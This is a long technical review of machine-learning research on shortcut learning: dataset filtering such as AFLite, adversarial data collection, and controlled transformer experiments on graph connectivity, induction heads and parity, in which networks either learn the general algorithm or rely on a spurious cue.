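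Boland and colleagues balance only a small, hand-picked set of scans and train a "teacher" network on it. A second network trains on the full, biased dataset while learning to match the teacher's predictions at several layers. In many of their tests, the second network did about as well as a network trained on unbiased data. The choice of layers matters because a shortcut that covers the whole image affects different layers than a shortcut in one spot. But whoever picks the small set still has to keep the shortcuts out of it.

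Network security researchers can sometimes collect new data instead. *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for doing this repeatedly. Researchers train a model, approximate it with a decision tree that a person can read, and look for rules that seem to depend on how or where the data was collected. They then collect new traffic designed to remove that cue, retrain the model and inspect it again. This lets them address shortcuts they had not listed at the start, including any that become visible only after they remove another. But they can still miss a shortcut, and Beltiukov and colleagues do not claim that the process guarantees a model that works on other networks.

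## What does removing data cost in coverage and ordinary accuracy?

Balancing UrbanCars for two shortcuts left about 80 of its 8,000 training images, and AFLite, which deletes the examples that simple classifiers can guess, removed two-thirds of SNLI. Deletion on this scale leaves fewer examples to learn from. It may also remove some kinds of input entirely and lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a model decides what to delete, the remaining data also reflect that model's particular weaknesses.

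### Fewer examples

Random deletion doesn't favour any kind of example, so it shows the effect of simply having fewer examples. When Le Bras and colleagues kept a random sixth of SNLI, RoBERTa lost only about four percentage points on ordinary pairs, so a large part of SNLI must be repetitive. ImageNet was less repetitive. When they kept a random 40% of its images, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.8% for their best network and from 78.4% to 65.9% for an older one.

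Removing data lowers accuracy more when the dataset is small. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) found that training RoBERTa on a random third of the data lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on SNLI but by 6.4 on WinoGrande, which had only about 40,000 examples.

Training on a well-chosen third of the data can reduce accuracy much less. To choose it, the researchers trained RoBERTa on the full dataset and recorded the probability it assigned to each example's correct label after each pass through the data. The average of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 has a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.29. Examples with high variability are "ambiguous". Those with low variability are "easy to learn" if their confidence is high and "hard to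 learn" if it is low.

The researchers then trained new models on different thirds of WinoGrande. They tested them on WinoGrande and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older set of similar puzzles:

| Training data | WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third chosen by AFLite | 76.8% | 86.6% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |
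| Highest-confidence third | 69.4% | 83.9% |

A model trained on the most ambiguous third of the data was nearly as accurate on WinoGrande as one trained on the whole dataset, and slightly more accurate on the other test. But a model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% did no better than chance, even after several restarts. Large models sometimes fail like this on small datasets, but training on a random sample of the same size worked. Replacing just a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones fixed the problem, and the model then beat the one trained on the random sample on WinoGrande. Replacing too many lowered accuracy again. So training seems to need some easy examples, which are the ones that filters delete.

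Filtering also tends to raise the proportion of labelling errors in a dataset. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a classifier to spot wrong labels from confidence alone, and it flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 examples. In a sample that two of the researchers relabelled, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. If a filter cut SNLI to 92,000 examples but kept all the flagged ones, they would make up 16% of the dataset instead of 3%.

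### Parts of the task that disappear

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) warn that filtering can remove whole skills from a dataset. For example, if the filtering model already handles negation well, the filter may delete most examples with negation, even though the task includes it. They were writing about test sets, but filtering can remove skills from a training set in the same way.

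Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) show in *Generalized but not Robust?* how filtering can leave gaps in training data. They labelled 10,000 points by their distance from a centre, then placed a fifth of them in two clusters, one for each label, on opposite sides. A model could therefore guess many labels from the side alone. AFLite, set to keep a tenth of the data, removed both clusters entirely, so the training set no longer covered those areas, even though the removed points had correct labels.

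*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such gaps in tasks that combine several modules. Each module was a simple operation on a string of letters, such as sorting the letters or extracting the vowels. Each problem applied several modules in sequence, and the test used orders missing from the training data. Module coverage is the extent to which the training data include each module in the same positions and next to the same neighbours as in the test.

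For each position, they measured the mismatch as

mismatch = sum over modules of P(test) × ln[P(test) / P(training)]

where P is the share of sequences that have the module in that position. Suppose there are two modules and each comes first in half of the test sequences. If one of them comes first in only 10% of the training sequences, the mismatch is 0.51. At 1% it is 1.61, and if the module never comes first in training, it is infinite.

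Accuracy fell steadily as the average mismatch grew, even for models trained on the result of every step, which had been nearly perfect on new orders when coverage was even. Having fewer distinct orders in the training data caused part of the fall, but a control for this showed that coverage mattered too. Accuracy fell faster when the data also contained a shortcut. Some pairs of orders, such as sorting before or after shifting each letter forward by one, give the same result for many strings, so a model can sometimes answer a new problem by treating it as a familiar one.

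Pruthi and colleagues varied coverage directly and did not test filtering, but filtering can also reduce coverage. Suppose "sort" comes first in 20 training sequences, all of them easy to guess. A filter may delete all 20, while randomly deleting 80% of the data would leave about four. If "sort" never came first in the original data, the model could not learn that case from any subset of it, so someone would have to add examples.

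### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

Gokhale and colleagues compared filtering with adding other datasets for the same task, adding altered copies of the training examples (augmentation), and changing the training method so that the model relies less on shortcuts (debiasing). They tested each method on ordinary inputs, inputs from other sources, and inputs with small changes meant to cause errors, such as swapped letters or synonyms.

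For question answering, their filter used models that guessed the answer from the passage without seeing the question. It kept the tenth of the examples on which those models did worst. For handwritten digits, they used AFLite:

| Method | Questions, ordinary | Questions, other sources | Questions, small changes | Digits, ordinary | Digits, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 63.8% | 32.9% | 59.5% | 98.4% | 46.0% |
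| Added datasets | 65.1% | 42.7% | 61.0% | 98.5% | 47.4% |
| Augmentation | 63.8% | 32.4% | 60.5% | 99.3% | 53.2% |
| Debiasing | 64.6% | 34.3% | 60.6% | 98.9% | 68.7% |
| Filtering | 49.6% | 21.4% | 47.4% | 95.3% | 33.7% |

Filtering was the worst method in every column of the results table. It nearly tripled the error rate on ordinary digits, from 1.6% to 4.7%, and did worse than leaving the data unchanged against all ten kinds of deliberate attack on the digit images.

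Much of this loss could come from having only a tenth of the data. Gokhale and colleagues checked this for digits by comparing filtered sets with random sets of the same size. Models trained on the random sets were more accurate on digits from other sources, so AFLite's choice of examples also reduced accuracy in that case. The researchers did not report the same check for question answering.

Natural language inference was the exception. Filtering raised average accuracy on other test sets from 61.7% to 65.8%, while the other three methods reached 63.1–63.4%. However, nearly all the scores behind the 65.8% are identical to ones Le Bras and colleagues had already published, so the gain is not independent support for filtering.

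Filtering's effect on ordinary accuracy is also unclear for this task. Gokhale and colleagues report a drop from 89.6% to 62.6%, but Le Bras and colleagues had reported the 62.6% for a test set that was itself filtered. The true drop was probably smaller. On one slightly altered version of the ordinary test, the model trained on filtered data scored 72.3%, compared with 89.4% for the model trained on unfiltered data. The other methods also lowered ordinary accuracy, to 87.8% with added data, 87.2% with augmentation and 81.8% with debiasing.

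Sachdeva (2021), in *We Need to Talk About Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, suggests why filtering makes models more sensitive to small changes. A large group of similar examples can create a shortcut, but it also contains many slightly different wordings with the same label, so deleting the group removes those wordings along with the shortcut.

### A dataset shaped by one model

A filter deletes different amounts of data depending on which model supplies its features. With the same stricter settings, AFLite kept 138,000 SNLI training examples when it used features from an older model, 109,000 with BERT and 92,000 with RoBERTa.

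Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tried 18 models as the filter on four datasets. They filtered only the test data, so their results don't show how filtering affects training. Stronger filtering models left tests that were harder for all the models. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it.

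The ranking of the models also changed with the filter. Almost every model fell in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. Chance can reorder scores that are that close together, but it should move some models up as well as down. Stronger filters also left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed about the label.

People can target a model too, by writing new examples that it gets wrong. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, in which they asked 741 crowd workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some tried to fool BERT, some tried to fool another model, ELECTRA, and the rest wrote questions without a model. Workers earned $0.75 for five questions, plus $0.15 for each one that fooled the model.

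The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. They then trained BERT on each set and tested it on other datasets, including BioASQ, which has biomedical questions, and SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia:

| Training questions | "When" questions, out of 1,130 | BioASQ | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 148 | 35.1% | 56.4% |
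| Written to fool BERT, random sample | 103 | 30.3% | 51.9% |
| Written to fool BERT, successful only | 50 | 23.5% | 42.6% |

(The counts of "when" questions come from the matching validation sets.)

BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus stopped asking about them. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT removed still more date questions. Accuracy fell at each step, although the number of training questions stayed the same. BERT did significantly better on nine of 12 outside datasets after training on the ordinary questions than after training on the ones that fooled it. The adversarial questions helped on other adversarial tests. On questions that other researchers had collected to fool RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model scored 21.9% after training on the questions that fooled BERT and 12.8% after training on the ordinary ones.

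Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, argued that a single round of data collection is too short. If researchers retrain the model after every round, workers have to keep finding new weaknesses. They collected 20 rounds of natural language inference data on ten passages, with 550 new hypotheses per round. One group of workers wrote against a model that was retrained each round, one against a fixed model and one without a model. They then tested models trained on each group's data on about 1,000 examples that experts had written without trying to fool a model.

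Ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds. By the end, the model trained on adversarial data from the retrained opponent made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. The adversarial data were also more varied and had weaker shortcuts. A model given only the hypotheses scored 69.7% on the adversarial data, compared with 75.4% on the ordinary data. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues calculate that the adversarial data were still better value.

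The two studies are compatible, because Wallace and colleagues wrote their test about the same ten passages as the training data. Models trained on each of the three kinds of data had about the same accuracy on HANS and MNLI, whose sentences come from other sources. Many rounds can therefore prevent the harm that comes from targeting one fixed model, but Wallace and colleagues' study doesn't show that they improve accuracy on new sources.

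### Deleting, adding or reweighting

In the toy set of 1,000 sentence pairs, deleting down to equal groups left 200 pairs, while adding anti-shortcut pairs gave 1,800. Reweighting keeps all 1,000, but relies heavily on the 100 anti-shortcut pairs. A standard estimate of how many equally weighted examples a weighted set is worth is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With the weights from earlier (5 and about 0.56), this gives 1,000² / 2,778, or 360.

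| Cost | Deleting | Adding | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data in the toy set | 200 | 1,800 | Worth about 360 |
| Coverage | Can remove a kind of input entirely | Can supply a missing kind, if the writers think of it | Removes nothing but can't supply what is missing |
| Ordinary accuracy, from Gokhale and colleagues | Down 14 points on questions and 3 on digits | Between 2.4 points down and 1.3 up on three tasks | Not tested |
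| Dependence on one model | High when a model chooses the deletions | High when writers target one fixed model | Only if a model sets the weights |

Deletion is still attractive when a dataset is large and repetitive, because nobody has to write new examples. As a compromise, Sachdeva made the SNLI examples that AFLite would delete adversarial and kept them in the training set. Sachdeva reports that this made the model much more robust to small changes without making it worse on data from other sources.

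## In controlled tasks, does the general algorithm form when the shortcut stops paying?

With photographs and film reviews, researchers usually can't write down the intended rule, so they infer what a model has learned from its test scores. In small artificial tasks, they can state both the algorithm and the shortcut exactly, and sometimes find each in the network's weights. SimpleLogic was such a task, but its problems contained too many cues to remove. Two later studies used tasks with one main shortcut. Networks learned the algorithm in a graph task once researchers deleted the examples that were too hard for the algorithm, and in a copying task they stopped using a shortcut even though it gave the right answer on every training example.

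### Which nodes are connected?

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to work out which nodes in a graph are connected. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by links, and two nodes are connected if a chain of links leads from one to the other. The network receives a table of the links and must fill in a table showing which pairs of nodes are connected. It solves a graph only if every entry is right.

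The training graphs had 20 nodes, and each possible link was present with 8% probability, so a node had about 1.5 neighbours on average. A two-layer transformer solved almost all new graphs of this kind, but almost none that consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate cliques of ten (groups in which every node is joined to every other). Changing the training settings and adding layers didn't help.

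The network was large enough for the task. The standard algorithm starts from the adjacency matrix *A*, a table with a 1 wherever two nodes are joined and a 0 elsewhere. Every node also counts as joined to itself. Multiplying the table by itself gives

(*A*²)ᵢⱼ = sum over *k* of *A*ᵢₖ × *A*ₖⱼ

which counts the two-step walks from node *i* to node *j*. A walk can pause at a node, so the entry is positive exactly when the nodes are at most two steps apart. In a chain of nodes 1–2–3–4, the entry for nodes 1 and 3 is 0 in *A* and 1 in *A*², while the entry for nodes 1 and 4 stays at 0 until *A*³. A high enough power of *A* therefore shows every connected pair.

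A transformer can compute high powers of *A* in a few layers. Each attention layer compares the nodes' rows with one another and uses the result to mix the rows, which in effect multiplies three copies of the current table. One layer can turn *A* into *A*³, and a second can turn *A*³ into *A*⁹. A network with *L* layers can therefore connect nodes up to 3ᴸ steps apart, a distance Ye and colleagues call its capacity. The nodes in a chain of ten are at most nine steps apart, so two layers are just enough.

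The researchers proved that 3ᴸ is also the upper limit for a simplified transformer whose weights are never negative. If such a network wrongly links two separate parts of a graph, they can build another graph that keeps the mistake and also contains a longer path. If it never makes that mistake, each layer can at most triple the distance information travels. Trained networks matched this limit even without the restriction on their weights. Simplified transformers with two and three layers were at least 99% accurate only for pairs up to 9 and 27 steps apart, respectively, and an ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps.

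### Two channels in the weights

To find out what the failing network had learned instead, Ye and colleagues looked at its weights. If renumbering the nodes makes no difference to how each layer works, the weights must split into two parts. For the part of the first layer that compares rows of *A*, the score between two nodes is

score(*i*, *j*) = *a* × (number of nodes joined to both) + *b* × degree(*i*) × degree(*j*)

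where a node's degree is its number of links, including the one to itself. The first term is the algorithmic channel. It combines information only between nodes that share a neighbour, and over several layers it computes the powers of *A*. The second term is the degree channel, which ignores paths and gives a high score to any two well-connected nodes.

The degree channel is useful on random graphs, where well-connected nodes usually belong to the same large component, but it is badly wrong on the test graphs. Two nodes in separate cliques of ten share no neighbours, but the product of their degrees is 10 × 10 = 100. The two ends of a chain are connected, but their product is only 2 × 2 = 4.

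Training went through two phases. In a one-layer network trained on graphs of eight nodes, both channels grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the algorithmic channel kept growing and the degree channel shrank, though it did not disappear. The researchers explain this by working out how the training error changes when the degree channel gets stronger. Up to a constant, the change is

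(sum over unconnected pairs of *D*) − (sum over connected pairs of *D* × (1 − *p*)/*p*)

where *D* is how much the channel raises a pair's score and *p* is the network's current probability that the pair is connected. If the total is positive, training weakens the channel. If it is negative, training strengthens it.

At first, *p* is low for every pair. A connected pair with a *p* of 0.1 counts nine times as much as an unconnected pair with the same *p*, so the degree channel grows. Once the network recognises the easy pairs, they hardly count.

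Suppose that a batch has 20 unconnected pairs and 100 connected ones, and that *D* is 1 for all of them. If *p* is 0.99 for every connected pair, the second sum is about 1, and the degree channel shrinks. But suppose two of the connected pairs are beyond the network's capacity, so the algorithmic channel can't raise their *p*. If their *p* stays at 0.05, these two pairs alone add 38 to the second sum, and the degree channel grows.

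Ye and colleagues proved that the degree channel ends at exactly zero if the first sum is larger than the second at the point where training settles. They assume this condition rather than derive it from the mix of graphs, so the argument depends heavily on the experiments.

### Deleting the graphs that are too hard

The obvious remedy is to delete every training graph in which two connected nodes are farther apart than the network can handle. For a one-layer network, this leaves only graphs whose connected nodes are at most three steps apart. When the researchers trained on these graphs, the algorithmic channel's share of the weights, measured by squared size, rose to nearly 100%. They then trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on 20-node graphs with a limit of nine steps. It solved the two-chain graphs that the network trained on all graphs had failed on, and it also did better on two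 cliques.

This is the opposite of adversarial filtering with AFLite, which deletes the examples that a simple model gets right. Ye and colleagues deleted the graphs that the intended algorithm would get wrong at this depth, which AFLite might well have kept because they are hard. The result is closer to Mulchandani and Kim's finding that the network learned to rely on glasses from the hardest photographs of men wearing them. In both cases, the network used the shortcut on examples that it could not easily handle in the intended way.

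The shortcut also remained informative after the deletion. Well-connected nodes in the remaining graphs are presumably still more likely to be connected to each other, so a network could still gain accuracy from degrees alone. But the degrees no longer added any information beyond what the algorithm could compute. Puli and colleagues found that this condition, called conditional independence, was not enough to stop ordinary training from picking up a shortcut. The results may differ because their classifier could memorise the exceptions to the shortcut. The two-layer transformers trained on a billion graphs and used each one only once, so memorising would have helped little.

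A few graphs beyond capacity did not undo the result. Ye and colleagues mixed them back into the training data at different rates, and the network still solved every two-chain graph as long as the algorithmic channel made up more than roughly 90% of the weights. This fits the formula above, because as the degree channel grows, it raises *p* for the pairs that are out of reach, and they contribute less. In the example, raising *p* from 0.05 to 0.2 would cut their contribution from 38 to 8.

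The drawback of this repair is that a network using only the algorithmic channel has to call two nodes ten steps apart unconnected, although the degree channel might have guessed correctly. The network has therefore learned the general algorithm only up to nine steps, and it would need another layer to go further.

### Why the hardest solvable graphs matter

Deleting too much training data brings the failure back. Ye and colleagues found that a one-layer network, which has a capacity of three steps, did best when they kept only graphs with distances of up to three. With a limit of two, it solved the shorter of two kinds of chain graph but failed on the longer. With a limit of four, it struggled on both.

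The theory does not predict the failure at two, since all of those graphs are within capacity. Ye and colleagues attribute it to transformers' general difficulty with inputs longer than those in training. They also take it as evidence that adding layers is not enough. A three-layer network has a capacity of 27, but no two nodes in a 20-node graph can be more than 19 steps apart, so none of its training data would exceed its capacity or come close to it. The right training set therefore depends on the network's depth.

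Earlier work had also found that such networks depend on which cases the training data cover. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained transformers to imitate 19 simple machines, each of which updates a state as it reads a sequence. The simplest is a switch that flips whenever the input is 1. They call a computation a "shortcut" if it takes far fewer steps than the sequence has symbols, and such a shortcut can be perfectly correct. For the switch, a network can count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is odd.

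The best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences for every machine. But the networks did worse on longer sequences and on sequences with unusual numbers of 1s. In 100 random bits, the count of 1s is nearly always between 35 and 65, so a network that has learned separately whether each count is odd hasn't been trained on counts like 20 or 80. When the researchers had the networks write down each intermediate state and favour recent ones, the networks instead learned the step-by-step method, which worked at unseen lengths and counts.

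*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim and He, 2024) found a similar effect in directed graphs. The network is given a start and a goal and must choose the next node on a path between them. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, which is roughly the number of steps the network has to search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Random graphs usually need a lookahead of only one or two, and a six-layer transformer trained on 883 million examples from such graphs was unreliable at a lookahead of five.

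The researchers then generated graphs in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. A network trained on these graphs was nearly perfect on every test set. They traced its computations and found that for each node, the network stored the set of nodes reachable from that node, and merged these sets layer by layer. This is much like computing powers of *A*.

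Saparov and colleagues added hard examples because random graphs contained too few long searches, whereas Ye and colleagues removed hard examples because some paths in their random graphs were too long for the model to handle. The two results are therefore compatible. However, Saparov's balanced graphs differed from the random ones both in how well heuristics worked and in how many long searches they contained, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The algorithm also didn't extend far past its training data, since a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

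### Copying the token after a trigger

In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a shortcut that makes no mistakes during training, unlike the degree rule in the graph task. Each input is a sequence of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. A trigger token appears twice, and the network has to predict the token after the second trigger, which is the same as the one after the first. The other tokens are random.

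One way to do this is with an induction head, an attention mechanism that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next. This works wherever the triggers are. But in the training data, the number of random tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer that follows it and the second trigger. If this number is 3, the triggers are at positions 4 and 9 and the answer is at position 5. In general, if the second trigger is at position *T*, the answer is at (*T* + 1)/2, so a network can copy the token at that position without searching for the first trigger.

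This positional shortcut gets 100% of the training examples right, so the spurious ratio is 1. It fails only when the two gaps differ. With gaps of 1 and 5, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is now at position 3, and the shortcut copies a random token from position 5.

Kawata and colleagues found that the choice between the two mechanisms depends on how varied the gaps are in training. They measure variety by the max-sum ratio:

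ratio = [largest value of *q*(*g*)/*g*] / [sum of *q*(*g*)/*g* over all gap lengths]

where *q*(*g*) is the share of training sequences with gap length *g*. If every gap is 5, the ratio is 1. If gaps of 5 to 9 are equally likely, the values of 1/*g* are 0.200, 0.167, 0.143, 0.125 and 0.111, which add up to 0.746, and the ratio is 0.200/0.746, or about 0.27. A few more cases, again with equally likely lengths, show how it behaves:

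| Gap lengths in training | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|
| 5 only | 1.00 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.44 |
| 5 to 9 | 0.27 |
| 10 to 14 | 0.24 |
| 5 to 14 | 0.17 |

The ratio falls when the range gets wider, and also when the same range moves to longer gaps.

### Why variety weakens a rule that is always right

The ratio comes from the first step of training. The researchers analysed a one-layer transformer whose weights start at zero and whose two weight matrices each receive one large gradient step. After these steps, its attention weights are a mixture of the two mechanisms.

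The positional part consists of separate links, each strengthened only by sequences of one length. Sequences with a gap of 3 train the network to attend from position 9 to position 5, and sequences with a gap of 4 train it to attend from position 11 to position 6. The induction part is a single link, from a trigger to the token that followed the same trigger earlier, and sequences of every length strengthen it. Longer sequences contribute less to both parts because attention starts out spread evenly over all the tokens. The strength of the strongest positional link relative to the induction link therefore equals the max-sum ratio.

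Having more kinds of trigger makes the induction head harder to learn. If there are several, the network needs an induction link for each, and each link gets only its share of the training data. The positional links are the same for all triggers. Kawata and colleagues proved that there are two thresholds, both proportional to

1 / (number of different triggers)

Below the lower threshold, the trained network copies correctly for every combination of gaps that fits in its input, but above the upper threshold it fails on some of them. The theorem doesn't cover what happens between the thresholds or give the constants, so it doesn't determine whether a ratio of 0.27 is low enough in a particular case.

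The theorem shows which kinds of variety are efficient. Suppose there are ten triggers and the threshold is exactly 0.1. If the gap lengths start at 1 and are equally likely, the training data need every length up to 12,367. If they start at 10, the data need only the lengths up to 26. The computation needed to process a sequence grows with the square of its length. Kawata and colleagues calculate that the mix requiring the least computation makes each length's share proportional to the length. With four triggers, gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% give a ratio of exactly 1/4.

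Experiments with the one-layer network fit the theory. Accuracy on unequal gaps tended to rise as the longest training gap increased, and with more triggers the network needed more varied training data to reach the same accuracy. Many of its errors were consistent with a positional rule, with the network copying from the halfway point or from the position that would have been right for the shortest training gap.

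So a model can abandon a shortcut that still always gives the right answer. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the variety reduced the shortcut's availability (how easy it is to learn) and left its predictivity (how often it is right) at 100%. The formula (*T* + 1)/2 looks simple to a person, but this network represents each position separately and has to learn the rule separately for each length. Another way of representing positions might make the same shortcut easy to learn again, and Kawata and colleagues list relative positions as an open question.

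The one-layer network was given the identity of the previous token at each position, which is half of what an induction head has to compute. Kawata and colleagues therefore trained a three-layer transformer without this information, using a standard optimiser for all its weights at once. More varied gaps again led to better accuracy on unequal gaps, but the change was more gradual. They stopped training when accuracy on ordinary sequences passed 90%, so the experiment shows which mechanism the network learned first but not which one it would have kept.

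### Memorised tasks and the length of training

An earlier study, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), shows why the stopping point could matter. It trained transformers to continue lists of numbers. Each list came from one of a fixed set of linear rules with eight coefficients, plus some noise, and the network had to work out the rule from up to 16 examples. The network could compare the examples with the training rules and average the rules that fitted best, or it could use ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the coefficients directly and also works for new rules.

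Comparing a list with the known rules always gives the lowest possible training error, because it uses the fact that no other rules occur. Even so, the networks stopped doing this when the number of rules passed a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Training on more lists from the same rules moved the network towards comparing with the memorised set when the number of rules was below the threshold, and towards ridge regression when it was above.

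Smaller networks trained on too few rules first came closer to ridge regression and then moved away from it. If the researchers had stopped training early, they might have concluded that those networks had learned the general method. Networks above the threshold kept getting closer to ridge regression, even with four times as much training. The three-layer copying network could follow either pattern.

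The smaller networks had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, and making them wider or deeper raised it. A larger network can probably memorise more rules before the general method becomes easier to learn. Widening the larger network did not change the threshold over the range tested. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

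### What carries over to large language models?

Some of these results hold outside the simplest settings. The limit of 3ᴸ and the benefit of deleting graphs beyond it also appeared in ordinary two-layer transformers. Saparov and colleagues rewrote their graphs as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and small networks trained from scratch on them behaved much as they had on the original graphs. But these sentences all follow one template, while ordinary text contains many shortcuts at once.

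The graph remedy is hard to apply to a language model because it requires knowing the model's capacity. Capacity is a simple function of depth for connectivity, but there is no comparable formula for summarising a contract or fixing a program, so a designer could not tell which examples are too hard to solve in the intended way. Variety is similarly hard to measure for a language model. Raventós and colleagues could count linear rules, but they point out that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them.

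Written reasoning may also raise the limit. Ye and colleagues excluded it to study what a network can do in a single pass. A model that writes down intermediate steps can work through a long path over many passes, so it might solve a graph that it couldn't solve by answering directly. Saparov and colleagues found that intermediate steps made their search task easier to learn, though their small transformers still had trouble as the graphs grew. Using more parameters did not solve this, but they tested networks trained only on this task, so the result is weak evidence about large pretrained models.

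The closest evidence on pretrained models is from *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), in which Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models, some already pretrained on text, to work out the final order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. The models consistently learned one of two methods. One merges neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then merges the results, and so on. The other first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible final orders, and then uses a similar merging process to choose among the rest. In some cases the second method was much less reliable on long sequences.

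The odd-or-even cue follows from the mathematics of rearrangements, so no choice of correct examples can make it false, much like the link between the number of rules and provability in SimpleLogic. Which method these models learned varied a great deal between training runs, so the data for the main task did not settle which algorithm formed. The researchers could still influence the choice by first training the model on another task that either encouraged or discouraged using the cue.

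## Can removing a shortcut make the general algorithm harder to learn?

In the copying task, networks learned the general algorithm more often when varied data made the shortcut harder to learn. *When Data Imbalance Helps* describes another small task where making the shortcut less accurate had the opposite effect. Two-layer transformers usually learned the intended rule when the shortcut was right on 90% of the training examples. They almost never learned it when the shortcut was right on only half, which is the proportion group balancing aims for.

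### Five numbers and the parity of their sum

Each example is a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the network has to work out whether their sum is odd or even (its parity). The shortcut is to answer with the parity of the largest number. For 3, 8, 14, 6 and 2, the sum is 33, which is odd, but the largest number is even, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If the 3 were a 4, the sum would be 34 and the shortcut would give the right answer.

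The researchers built training sets with spurious ratios of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each had 16,384 lists, so the balanced set was no smaller than the others. They trained every kind of network 30 times from different random starting weights, checking it regularly on 2,048 lists where the shortcut fails. A run counted as a success if the network got all of these right at any check. They then repeated the experiment with the parity of the first number as the shortcut. The table shows successful runs out of 30:

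| Spurious ratio | Largest number: one layer, one head | Largest number: two layers, two heads | First number: one layer, one head | First number: two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 23 | 2 | 23 |

(A head is one of the attention mechanisms that work side by side within a layer.)

When the shortcut was the largest number, a higher ratio helped the two-layer networks and hurt the one-layer ones. The two-layer networks trained at a ratio of 0.9 also averaged about 99% on lists where the shortcut holds, so they were not passing the test by always giving the opposite of the shortcut's answer.

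The researchers also trained networks to find the remainder when the sum is divided by 3. The shortcut was to answer with the first number's remainder, which would be correct a third of the time by chance. Two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 28 of 30 runs at a ratio of 0.15, in none at 0.33 and in 27 at 0.5, so moving the ratio away from chance in either direction helped.

When the shortcut was the largest number's remainder, the same networks succeeded in only 8, 1 and 5 runs. A one-layer, one-head network outperformed every two-layer network on this task, with 15 successes at 0.5. The researchers have no explanation for this. Balance was also harmless in an easier version of the parity task, which used numbers from 0 to 10. Two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in all ten runs at every ratio. The training set for this version could cover about 10% of all possible lists, compared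 with 0.5% in the main task.

With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks passed the test at a ratio of 0.9, but 15 of those 21 later went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut. All the networks were tiny. The researchers compared only datasets with different ratios and did not try reweighting or group DRO.

### Shortcut saturation

The researchers explain their results by "shortcut saturation". As in the graph task, examples that a network already gets right with high confidence produce almost no gradient. At a ratio of 0.9, the network quickly learns the shortcut, and most of the training examples reach this state. The anti-shortcut examples still have large errors, so their gradients dominate and push a sufficiently large network towards the full rule. The researchers put the advantage of the anti-shortcut examples at no less than

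*r* / (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the spurious ratio. This is 9 when *r* is 0.9. When *r* is 0.5, the shortcut is useless, so there is nothing to saturate and neither group gains an advantage.

The researchers' measurements partly fit this explanation. At a ratio of 0.9, the two-layer, two-head networks first concentrated their attention on the largest number, and the successful ones later shifted it away. By the end of training, the gradient from anti-shortcut examples was 16.8 times as large as the gradient from shortcut-consistent ones, while at a ratio of 0.5 the two were about equal. But these are correlations, and the researchers did not intervene on the gradients or the attention to test the explanation.

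At a ratio of 0.9, the one-layer, one-head networks had a gradient ratio of 8.8, yet all 30 stayed trapped on the shortcut. The researchers suggest that the shortcut and the full rule compete for the same weights in one layer, while a second layer leaves room for both. If so, the gradient imbalance alone is not enough for a network to escape the shortcut.

It may not even be an imbalance in the training signal. With the usual loss function, an example pushes on the network's output in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives the correct answer. Suppose a network uses only the shortcut and has learned to be 90% confident in it. A shortcut-consistent example then pushes with a strength of 0.1 and an anti-shortcut example with 0.9, which gives the ratio of 9. But out of every 100 training examples, 90 are shortcut-consistent and 10 are not, so the totals are

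90 × 0.1 = 9 and 10 × 0.9 = 9

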